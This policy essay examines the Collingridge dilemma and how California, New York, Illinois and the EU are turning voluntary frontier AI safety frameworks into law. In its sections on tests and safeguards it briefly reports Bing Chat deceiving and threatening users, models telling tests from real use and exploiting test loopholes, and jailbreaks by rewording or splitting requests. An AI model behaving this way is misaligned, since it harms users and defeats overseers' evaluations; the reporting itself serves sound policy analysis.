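# The Collingridge dilemma and when to turn voluntary AI safety practice into law

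## Voluntary safety practice and what it means to make it law

The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, is a problem about when to control a technology. Early on, control is easy, but nobody yet knows what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is plain, control has become difficult. The dilemma has clearly applied to artificial intelligence since 2023. The companies that build the most capable AI models voluntarily began testing them for dangerous abilities and publishing policies on what they will do about the results. Some governments have since turned parts of this practice into law, and others are debating whether to follow. They have to decide which practices to make compulsory, when to do so, and how easy the rules should be to undo if they prove to be a mistake.

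### Frontier AI and the compute threshold

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. These models are foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and can adapt to many tasks. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the term a little more narrowly, to mean highly capable foundation models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

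Legislators have dealt with the imprecision by setting compute thresholds, under which a law covers a model if its training used more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. California, New York and Illinois all set the number at 10²⁶. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need just over three years to do that many. The count includes any later training the developer adds to an existing model. According to a comparison by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), all three states reserve most of their duties for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

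Such a threshold is attractive because developers can apply it in advance. They know roughly how much computing they are about to buy, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. However, computing is only a stand-in for capability. Anderljung and colleagues offered it as an initial way to pick out models that deserve attention, and they warned that good data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less reliable over time, since a later model may do more with less computing and fall below it.

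### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies when it finds them. It typically has an entry for each kind of danger, such as cyberattacks or help with making weapons.

Suppose a developer is writing the entry on biological weapons. It starts by describing a capability in words, such as an example from the 2023 white paper in which the model allows a non-expert to design and synthesise a new weapon. Nobody can safely test for that directly, so the developer chooses substitutes. It might ask the model questions about laboratory technique, or run a trial in which one group of novices plans a harmless but comparable procedure with the model's help while another group has only a search engine. The testers have to try hard, because a half-hearted test can miss what a determined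 user would find. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager point out in a short summary of the white paper that researchers have regularly drawn new capabilities out of models by training them further, giving them tools or rewording the request.

Next the developer sets a threshold, the result at which it will treat the model as having the capability. In the imagined trial, the threshold might be that novices with the model succeed twice as often as novices without it. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer releases it with ordinary precautions. If it reaches the threshold, the entry commits the developer to particular safeguards. These could include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, limiting access to vetted customers, and guarding more closely against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that hold what it learned in training. If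 the safeguards fall short, the developer holds the model back. After release, the developer repeats the assessment if significant new information about the model's abilities emerges.

The developer makes every choice in this chain, including the substitute test, the factor of two and the judgement that a filter is good enough. Two companies can therefore each have a framework and accept very different amounts of risk.

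### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Governments first asked companies to promise to follow these practices. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, give outsiders a way to report flaws, and publish accounts of what their models could and could not do.

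Around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each committed to publish a safety framework stating the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

Both sets of promises are soft law, which covers commitments, codes and standards that set expectations but aren't directly enforced by courts or regulators. Hardening soft law means turning a practice that developers follow by choice into a legal duty, with a penalty for breaching it.

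In the findings of SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, California's legislature explained why it was making voluntary practice compulsory (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the policy database AGORA). It wrote that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, that state's frontier AI law, contains almost the same sentence. Both legislatures let the practice develop before making it compulsory. This lowers the chance that the law requires something unworkable, since several companies were already doing it, but it also means that the law started from whatever those companies had found acceptable.

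### From private policy to licence

From least to most binding, a safety practice can be a private policy, a public commitment, a code of practice, a disclosure duty, an audited duty or a licence requirement. These forms differ in who writes the rule, who checks that developers follow it, what happens if they don't, and how the rule can be changed.

When a company keeps a safety policy private, its managers write it, its staff check compliance, and the managers can change it whenever they like. A breach brings no outside penalty. If the company makes the same promise publicly, journalists, researchers and competitors can compare its conduct with the promise, and a breach does some damage to its reputation. The company can still withdraw the promise if it is willing to accept criticism.

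A company shares the drafting of a code of practice with other parties. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a process involving many parties to set safety standards and revise them quickly as the technology changed. Signing a code is normally optional, but the code can be based on binding law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice gives them one recognised way to meet those duties. A developer that declines to sign still has these duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

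A disclosure duty makes the state an enforcer. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework covering topics the legislature chose, but the developer still chooses the thresholds and safeguards. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks commitments in its own framework that would have been voluntary in 2024.

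The developer may also change its framework. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. So a company breaks the law if it ignores an inconvenient threshold, but may well stay within the law if it loosens the threshold and explains why. The fine is also modest, at most 0.2 per cent of the lowest annual revenue at which a developer counts as "large", so much of the pressure to comply presumably has to come from publicity. Analysts for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach", which seems a fair description of its enforcement.

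An audited duty adds an outside checker with access to the developer's files. Illinois is the first US state to legislate for one, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to verification. From January 2028, a large developer there must hire an independent auditor every year, hand over unredacted documents, and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and banned fees that depended on the result. The auditor must decide whether the developer substantially complied with the statute. Since the developer still sets its own thresholds, an auditor could presumably give a clean report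 to a company that had followed a weak framework.

Under a licence, a developer needs an authority's permission before it deploys a model or, in stricter versions, before it trains one. Under the less strict options, the developer acts first and answers for it afterwards. The licensing authority applies the standard case by case and can stop the activity by refusing permission, which would hurt a large company far more than a $1 million fine. The 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as one option, but its summary left open whether licensing was warranted or feasible at the time.

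None of the three state laws goes that far, though New York and Illinois come close in form. Under New York's Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Illinois's engrossed bill had the same rule, and Wilson Sonsini reports that the signed law sets fines of $1,000 a day for failing to file. The New York State Senate's text requires the statement to give the developer's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and lets the office that receives it ask for more. But the office does not have to find the model safe before the developer goes ahead.

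Rules generally become harder to change towards the top of the ladder, but two laws on the same rung can differ a good deal in how easy they are to change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the key definitions every year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act and consider further reporting requirements, so the state can extend the duty or trim some of the detail without another vote of the legislature.

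Much also depends on which parts of voluntary practice a legislature makes mandatory. It can require a developer to have a framework, require the developer to follow it, or dictate the thresholds and safeguards inside it. The three states do only the first two. A company can move its own badly placed threshold within weeks, whereas a badly placed statutory threshold would bind every developer until a legislature or regulator corrected it. But a company can also move its own threshold for bad reasons, which a statutory threshold would prevent. The white paper's summary includes both worries. It raises the question of how to avoid locking in "ineffective or inappropriate standards", and it lists moving too slowly, relative to the pace of AI progress, among the risks that regulators had to weigh.

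### What is binding in December 2026

The three state laws follow a common template but take effect at different times. California's has been in force since January 2026 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state has already opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17 (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Most of the Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but Wilson Sonsini gives January 1, 2028 for the framework and audit provisions. A developer's published framework can therefore be enforceable in California but voluntary in Illinois until then.

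Federal law imposes no comparable duty. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord that technology executives signed with President Trump in September as voluntary. It also reports that lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a federal law or on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. One bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to developers that train models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill originally barred states from adding certain duties of their own, but that one of its two sponsors proposed in November that stronger state laws should survive.

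| Jurisdiction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Binding: risk assessment, documentation and incident reporting for the most capable general-purpose models; signing the code of practice is voluntary |
| California | Binding: publishing and following a safety framework, reports on new models, incident reporting |
| New York | Not yet binding: framework, model reports, incident reporting and registration all start on January 1, 2027 |
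| Illinois | Not yet binding: registration and incident reporting start on January 1, 2027, the framework and yearly audit on January 1, 2028 |
| US federal level | Voluntary: safety frameworks, testing before release, internal and external audits |

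## Collingridge's argument and his own remedy

Collingridge set out the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In his account, people can avoid a technology's unwanted effects only if they know that it has, or will have, harmful effects and are able to change it in a way that avoids them. He argued that one or both of these conditions are often missing.

Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on oil reserves or the effects on social life. By the time he wrote, anyone could see these effects, but the car had become very hard to change.

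Collingridge never wrote the dilemma out as a formal argument. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, did it for him. Slightly reworded, one of his versions runs:

1. A society tries to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they appear.
2. If it relies on early prediction, the attempt fails because the predictions are unreliable.
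3. If it relies on reacting, the attempt fails because the technology has become too rigid.
4. So the attempt fails either way.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 2 is the information problem, which Collingridge called the prediction horn, and premise 3 is the power problem, which he called the control horn. He thought that most people who had tried to resolve the dilemma had challenged premise 2 by looking for better methods of prediction, and that they were bound to fail. He instead challenged premise 3, arguing that a technology need not become rigid if people develop it through decisions that are easy to correct.

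Collingridge's wording was also milder than the formal version. He wrote that controlling a technology is "difficult, and not rarely impossible", and that late control is "costly and slow". A few cases of successful control therefore don't refute him.

### Deciding under ignorance

Writers who cite the dilemma often leave out most of the remedy. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes how writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge but seldom engage with his arguments in any depth. Responsible innovation is a movement that wants researchers and funders to consider the public's values from an early stage.

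The remedy follows from his view of what decision-makers can know. A standard way to make a risky decision is to list the possible outcomes, give each one a probability and a value, and choose the option with the highest expected value. Collingridge thought this was impossible for a new technology because nobody can list all the outcomes, let alone say how likely they are. He called this deciding under ignorance, as opposed to deciding under risk. He also followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it. Collingridge thought that nobody can fully justify a decision either, so decision-makers should expect to be wrong and make their mistakes easy to discover.

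He gave this advice in three forms, which he regarded as equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can soon undo at little expense. (AI researchers use "corrigible" for a system that lets people correct it or switch it off, which is a different idea.)

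How corrigible a decision is depends largely on its error cost, its control cost and time. The error cost is what people lose while a mistaken decision stands, compared with what they would have had from the right one. The control cost is what they give up to apply a remedy. The time includes both how long it takes to discover the mistake and how long the remedy takes to work.

Suppose a city is choosing a heating system, and a wrong choice would cost it $1 million a month. If it buys many small units, it would notice a mistake within six months and could replace them in another six for $5 million, bringing the total to $17 million. If it builds one large plant, it might need five years to notice the mistake and five more to replace the plant for $100 million, bringing the total to $220 million. The monthly error cost is the same in both cases. Slightly more than half of the difference comes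 from the delay, and the rest from the higher control cost.

Collingridge wanted to shorten the delay through monitoring, a continuous search for error in the real consequences of a decision, for established technologies as well as new ones. Where people can't estimate the control cost in advance, he advised them to prefer options with low fixed costs, because they will have less to write off if they change course.

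### The obstacles he named

A technology becomes entrenched as investments, users, institutions and other technologies come to depend on its current form. Collingridge stressed the links between technologies, which mean that people can't change one without changing many others. For example, a country that wants cars to run on a different fuel may also have to change its engines, refineries and filling stations.

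Competition between firms, countries or regional blocs can also make it harder to change course. Once rivals all assume that a particular technology is the future, they try to outdo each other at it, stop exploring alternatives and become less critical of their shared approach. If every car maker competed on engine power, for example, none would have much reason to ask whether people needed such powerful cars.

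Collingridge's "hedging circle" came from energy planning. Planners expected demand for electricity to grow, and they assumed generous growth because they thought of error mainly as supplying too little. So they built more large power stations. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more, which made the forecast seem right, and the planners repeated the process. Within the circle, another large station always appeared to have a lower error cost than smaller local supplies or more efficient use. The planners never tested these alternatives, so they could not discover that they were wrong.

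Collingridge also blamed dogmatism, especially among experts. In the 1930s Robert Kehoe was the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment, and officials came to rely on his findings for a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. Collingridge worried about fields in which a few people dominate, one side has most of the money, or secrecy rules protect the key facts from criticism. He didn't object to experts who disagree or who argue for a policy.

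The last obstacle is scale. Collingridge found long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and a dependence on specialised infrastructure in system-built high-rise buildings, large irrigation schemes, the American space shuttle and nuclear power. The builders of a nuclear power station commit most of the money years before they can discover a mistake by operating it. A large plant may produce cheaper electricity if the decision to build it was right, but a mistake is far slower and more expensive to correct. He concluded that people should avoid any decision they can't take in small steps.

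### Objections to the remedy

Croy accepts that corrigibility matters but points out that it costs money. In the heating example, suppose the small units cost $20 million more to buy, and either system is equally likely to be a mistake. The small units save $203 million if there is a mistake and nothing if there isn't, so they are worth buying only if the chance of a mistake is above roughly one in ten. The city can't know whether the chance is that high without making some prediction, yet Collingridge had said that reliable prediction was impossible at this stage. Croy notes that nobody in 1908 could have estimated even the cost of monitoring cars for air pollution, since the means of doing it didn't exist.

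Collingridge answered in his next book, *Critical Decision Making* (1982), that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. This seems right, since a planner can see that a plant has a ten-year lead time before knowing what will go wrong with it. But, as Croy replies, people build systems to achieve goals, and flexibility justifies its drawbacks only if the mistakes it guards against are likely or serious enough. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, it may be more reasonable to accept a less flexible approach.

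A better defence can be drawn from Genus and Stirling's account, in which the knowledge that helps people avoid big mistakes can come from similar past decisions. Even if the city knows nothing about how its own plant will perform, it can find out how often large plants have disappointed other cities. This concedes Croy's main point, since it is still prediction, but it is much less demanding than forecasting the social effects of the car.

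Croy also attacks the advice to keep options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and their number is practically infinite, so counting them doesn't help. People want to keep the *desirable* options, which again they can't identify without some foresight. (Economists who estimate option value, the value of keeping a choice open, face the same difficulty.) His own solution is to reject premise 1, because most technologies are neither wholly unpredictable nor already too rigid to change. An engineer in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. When people know very little, Croy recommends developing varied alternatives and making sure that some of them are corrigible. As people learn more, they can choose among the alternatives with greater confidence.

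Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question the picture behind the dilemma, which they trace to three assumptions:

- On time, it assumes that technologies move along a line from research to market, with an early stage and a late one. Collingridge was not very specific about where either stage begins.
- On knowledge, it assumes that people need factual predictions of consequences. Liebert and Schmidt think that they can also examine what researchers intend, and that this is possible from the start because so much modern research has a practical purpose.
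- On power, it assumes a controller who stands outside the technology, such as a government that passes laws, and adjusts it as an engineer adjusts a machine. Researchers and others on the inside can also shape what they are making.

These are fair criticisms of the dilemma as people usually state it, but they weaken his remedy less. Liebert and Schmidt say that Collingridge criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep technology controllable. He also rejected the charge that he separated technology from society, replying in 1985 that technology's story "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Liebert and Schmidt's more serious complaint about the remedy is that applying his criteria strictly might stop people developing new technologies altogether. Their own ideas don't eliminate the problem either, and they say they don't expect them to. In a later article,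 *Ambivalences at the core of the scientific-technological dynamic* (2018), they argue that the gap between basic research and usable technology is closing, so later attempts at correction can hardly succeed. If they are right, people have to look for problems even earlier, when they know least about them.

The assumption about power matters for frontier AI because the developers who write safety frameworks are insiders. They know more than a legislature about what their models can do, and they can change a model before releasing it. But they also have a commercial interest in the result, so their ability to shape the technology doesn't guarantee that they will shape it well.

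Nordmann (2010), in *A forensics of wishing*, objects more radically that it is a mistake to treat the dilemma as a problem to be solved. People who do so are looking for the right moment to intervene, when they know enough about distant outcomes to turn side effects into results that everyone has agreed on. Nordmann argues that no such moment exists, because people can act only in the present. He accepts that we create the conditions for the future, but says this is quite different from deciding what it will be like. He suggests that people who assess technology should study the wishes and promises that drive it, since these can be examined today.

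Nordmann's objection applies mainly to people who use the dilemma to look for perfect timing. He acknowledges in a note that Collingridge wanted a kind of ongoing control and did not expect to escape the dilemma by knowing the future. Nordmann also describes societies that learn by trying something, observing the effects and adjusting, which is close to what Collingridge recommended. Legislatures can take the objection as a warning that there may be no best date for a law, and that what they do after passing it may matter more than when they pass it.

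Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to take part in decisions about it, but didn't explain how to identify them, involve them, or give them any influence over more powerful interests. In a 1992 book, he did say that learning by trial and error needs different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. This gives weaker groups some protection, but it presumably also slows correction, since any group that benefits from a mistake could block the remedy. Genus and Stirling also doubt that small steps are enough for problems such as climate change, which call for large and urgent changes.

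The gap matters because people have to agree that something is a mistake before anyone will correct it. A developer might think a safety threshold is too strict while the developer's critics think it is too lax. They could use Collingridge's quantities to work out how hard the threshold would be to change, but not to decide whose judgement should count.

### Forty years of risk regulation

Collingridge drew mostly on experience from the 1960s and 1970s. Around 2016, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson compared the dilemma with what had happened since (Parson, *Social Control of Technological Risks*). He concluded that the tension between knowledge and control is real, but rich democracies have managed many technological risks well. He sorted the cases into six rough types.

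| Type of risk | Examples | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Managed well* | | | |
| New technology that causes harm in a familiar way | Pollutants from combustion | Good | Late, but it catches up |
| System with precautions built in | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Weak | Strong |
| Danger from research itself | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders | Very weak | Very strong |
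| *Managed badly* | | | |
| Newly discovered way of causing harm | CFCs and the ozone layer | Late and disputed | Established industries resist |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, climate engineering | Weak | Spread across many users |
| Loosely defined technology | Genetically modified organisms, nanotechnology, AI | Weak and uneven | Rules easily miss their target |

Familiar harms are manageable because the chemistry is already known, even when the machine is new. Regulators can measure what a machine emits even if they don't understand how it works. They often act late, after millions of polluting cars are on the road, and then catch up as the harm grows and cleaner methods get cheaper. Parson adds that this works only if the damage is gradual and reversible.

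Nuclear power is a more surprising success, since Collingridge saw it as one of the worst cases of his dilemma. Parson reports that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that no deaths are projected. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and he cites a projection of about 4,000 premature deaths from cancer. He compares this with an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010. Nobody could fully analyse how a reactor might fail, but engineers could add several layers of protection. Competent organisations ran fairly few plants, and almost nobody opposed strict safety controls in principle. Parson admits that a few decades may be too short to judge a system whose worst accidents are very rare.

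Parson is less sure about the risks from research. In the 1970s some biologists feared that organisms with recombined DNA might spread disastrously. Scientists paused the work while they assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and no disaster followed. Funding bodies can impose such a pause because they pay for much of the work and the researchers form a small community. But Parson allows that the experts may have been lucky, in which case their risk assessment was more like a ritual.

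He classes artificial intelligence as a loosely defined technology, one of the types that societies have managed badly. People give one name to a varied set of methods and uses, then argue about the name. Laws aimed at such a technology tend to cover too much or too little, and small technical advances can take work outside a fixed legal boundary, as happened with attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. A compute threshold gives frontier AI a much clearer boundary than "AI" has, but technical advances can undermine that boundary too.

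Frontier AI also fits Parson's description of technologies whose harm depends on how people respond. The same model can help a student with chemistry or help someone make a weapon, depending on what its millions of users ask. Frontier AI is closer to nuclear power in one respect, because only a few rich companies can afford to train the largest models, so a government knows where to find them. But it lacks the other advantages that made nuclear power manageable. Developers can't yet rely on layers of protection with a comparable record, and politicians still disagree about whether strict controls are needed. Overall, frontier AI seems to be one of the hard cases, though having so few developers makes some kinds of control easier than usual.

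In hard cases, Parson advises regulators to act earlier and on weaker evidence than they are used to, even at the risk of controlling too much. He therefore wants controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn, and he would give technical bodies more authority to adjust them. He recognises that this would shift some power away from elected legislatures, which raises again Genus and Stirling's question of who decides.

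### Applying the test to laws

Parson's advice extends Collingridge's test from technologies to the laws that govern them. A legislature that passes an early AI law is also deciding under ignorance, and it can ask the same questions about the law: how long it would take to discover that the law was wrong, how much harm it would do in the meantime, and how hard it would be to change.

The answers vary between parts of the same statute. Under California's SB 53, a developer can quickly correct a badly chosen threshold in its own framework, but only the legislature can correct the compute threshold. The state monitors its definitions through a yearly review, which should help it discover mistakes sooner but doesn't guarantee that they will be fixed. A wrong licensing standard would probably do more harm than a wrong threshold of either kind, because it could stop a useful model from reaching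 anyone. The mistake might also be hard to notice, since nobody can observe the benefits of a model that was never released.

Laws can become entrenched too. Companies hire compliance staff, auditors build businesses around the required audits, and firms that have paid to meet a standard may want new competitors to have to meet it as well. A law may therefore be harder to change after ten years than after one.

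Croy's objection also applies here, because easily corrected laws have drawbacks. Developers find it harder to plan around rules that may change, and the power to fix bad rules quickly also lets a regulator weaken good ones under pressure. How flexible a law should be depends on how likely it is to be wrong and which kind of error would do more damage, so legislators still have to make some prediction.

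The same test applies to a decision not to legislate. That decision is formally highly corrigible, since a legislature can pass a law next year. But Collingridge called time a "powerful closer of options", and the control cost rises if the technology becomes entrenched in the meantime. Legislators who choose to wait therefore need a way to notice that waiting was a mistake, and enough power left to correct it.

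## What an early AI law can get wrong

Anyone who drafts an early law on frontier AI assumes that a certain harm is real, that tests can detect the abilities behind it, that the required safeguards work, and that the law covers the models that could cause the harm. These four assumptions make up the information problem for frontier AI, and any of them can be wrong while the others are right. For example, legislators might be right that AI could help people make biological weapons, but choose a test that doesn't measure that ability or a threshold that excludes the models that have it. Since 2023, people have had to revise their views on all four.

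### Which harms are real

One of the main fears behind safety frameworks is that a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Most of the early public evidence came from written exercises. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on safe tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

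The main measure was whether a participant could grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Four people in the AI group did all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent would succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it.

The danger may still have been real. So few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The AI group also did somewhat better along the way. In that group 68.8 per cent grew the cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and a larger share completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards,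 they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The participants were also novices at using AI. They had four hours of training, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. A person with laboratory training might get much more from the same model. The models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released more capable ones. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, so a real attempt would be harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is a good reason to doubt that AI had made novices dangerous by 2025, but it is weak evidence about newer models or more skilled users.

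In 2025, multiple AI developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from over 100 experts. A legislature would probably want stronger evidence of danger before imposing a duty on everyone.

### Whether tests measure what they claim

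Frontier models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Anyone relying on those scores would have expected the AI group to do far better than it did. Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap exists partly because experts write the test questions. Unlike experts, novices often don't know what to ask or can't spot a wrong answer. The models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, for example. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

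Bengio and colleagues call this general problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that test results from before a model's release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world. Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Since the 2025 edition of their report, it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so developers could miss a dangerous ability.

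Sometimes a test measures the wrong thing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. If a law had required high scores on those benchmarks, developers could have complied by making their models more capable.

Even a well-designed test may not give a regulator a clear answer. Suppose a law required extra safeguards once novices succeeded twice as often with a model as without it. In the biology trial, which followed 153 people for eight weeks, the AI group succeeded 0.79 times as often as the group without AI on the main measure. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true ratio could have been above or below two. The legislature would have to decide in advance whether the safeguards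 apply when a trial of this size leaves the answer uncertain.

### Which safeguards work

In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web. Users found that it sometimes became deceptive or aggressive and even threatened them. Microsoft presumably thought its precautions were adequate, but it had to change them. Casper and colleagues report that Microsoft never published an account of what went wrong, so other developers and legislators learned little from the failure.

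Safeguards have improved since then. Bengio and colleagues say it has become harder to trick a model into giving harmful answers, but that users can still sometimes do it by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. They don't recommend a particular policy, but they say several layers of safeguards are more robust than one.

Whether a safeguard works also depends on who is trying to defeat it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling how people use a model. Fifteen of them rely on technology that large providers already use commercially, but none was rated adequate against a powerful state running the model itself. Users who can fine-tune a model (train it further) can also remove its built-in protections. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

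A law that required developers to train their models to refuse dangerous requests could work well for a model that people use through a company's website. It would do much less if the developer had published the model's weights, since other people could train the refusals away and the developer could not recall the copies.

### Which models are dangerous

Legislators who chose compute thresholds assumed that models trained with more computing are more dangerous. This was reasonable for several years. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Larger runs improved performance so regularly that developers could roughly forecast the result. Regulators could also concentrate on the few companies that could afford such runs.

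By January 2025, when Caputo was writing, journalists were reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large training runs, and some researchers thought that good training text was running out. Developers had also found that models gave better answers when they did more computing each time someone used them. Models built to do this, called "reasoning" models, work through many intermediate steps before they answer.

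Each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If OpenAI had continued that trend with GPT-5, released in August 2025, it would have used about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining, ten times the threshold in the three state laws. Instead, it used less than it had for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the training that follows pretraining.

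A threshold that counts only the computing used in training can miss a dangerous model, because computing done when people use the model can also make it more capable. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations solves a difficult problem in 10 per cent of attempts, and its user can check whether an answer works. If the attempts are independent, making 22 of them raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 per cent, while the training total stays at 10²⁴ operations.

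Ansari gives a similar illustration for a whole model, using hypothetical figures. An ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that does more work on each answer. The second model would be at a hundredth of the state threshold and a tenth of the EU's, since the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

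Letting a model try again won't help if it has no chance of solving the problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes plateaus like this as the main limit on the technique, and gives the example of a GPT-4-level model, which might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount of computing.

Developers might also try to stay below a threshold by training in stages. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer that fine-tunes a model just below the threshold instead of training a new one from scratch, which would have crossed it. The state laws count later training toward the total. Counting the computing done during use would be much harder, because a developer can't know in advance how much its customers will use the model.

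Thresholds can also become too broad, as cheaper computing lets more ordinary models exceed them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. This would spare some developers unnecessary work but exclude more of the smaller reasoning models, so no single threshold can correct both errors.

Caputo's account may become just as dated. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned to scale up post-training, and Bengio and colleagues report that more computing power in pretraining still improves models. Caputo recognised that scaling might recover. If legislators had rewritten their laws in early 2025 on the assumption that pretraining would no longer be scaled up, they might have had to rewrite them again.

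Ansari concludes that a threshold isn't enough by itself, which seems right. The EU partly addresses this by letting the European Commission decide that a model below the threshold has the same kind of capabilities as models above it. Caputo still expects officials to rely on the threshold, since they have limited resources and it gives them a clear cut-off.

A comprehensive AI law has to settle whether to regulate models, systems or companies, and Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that the right answer depends on techniques that keep changing. He was writing in July 2025, just after the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In his account, the EU first tried to regulate AI systems in use, then belatedly added rules for general-purpose models, and then had to adjust those rules when reasoning models arrived. He thinks SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor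 vetoed in 2024, would have had similar trouble with its threshold.

He nevertheless opposed the moratorium, because a new technique could raise capabilities suddenly and governments might need to act fast. He also supports whistleblower protection, reporting duties and outside testing, which don't depend much on how a model works, though he thinks these measures are too small for the problem. So his argument is a reason to delay a detailed and comprehensive law, but not every early law.

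### How much evidence to require

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in capabilities, or make it too late to reduce the risk. The 2026 edition adds that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures.

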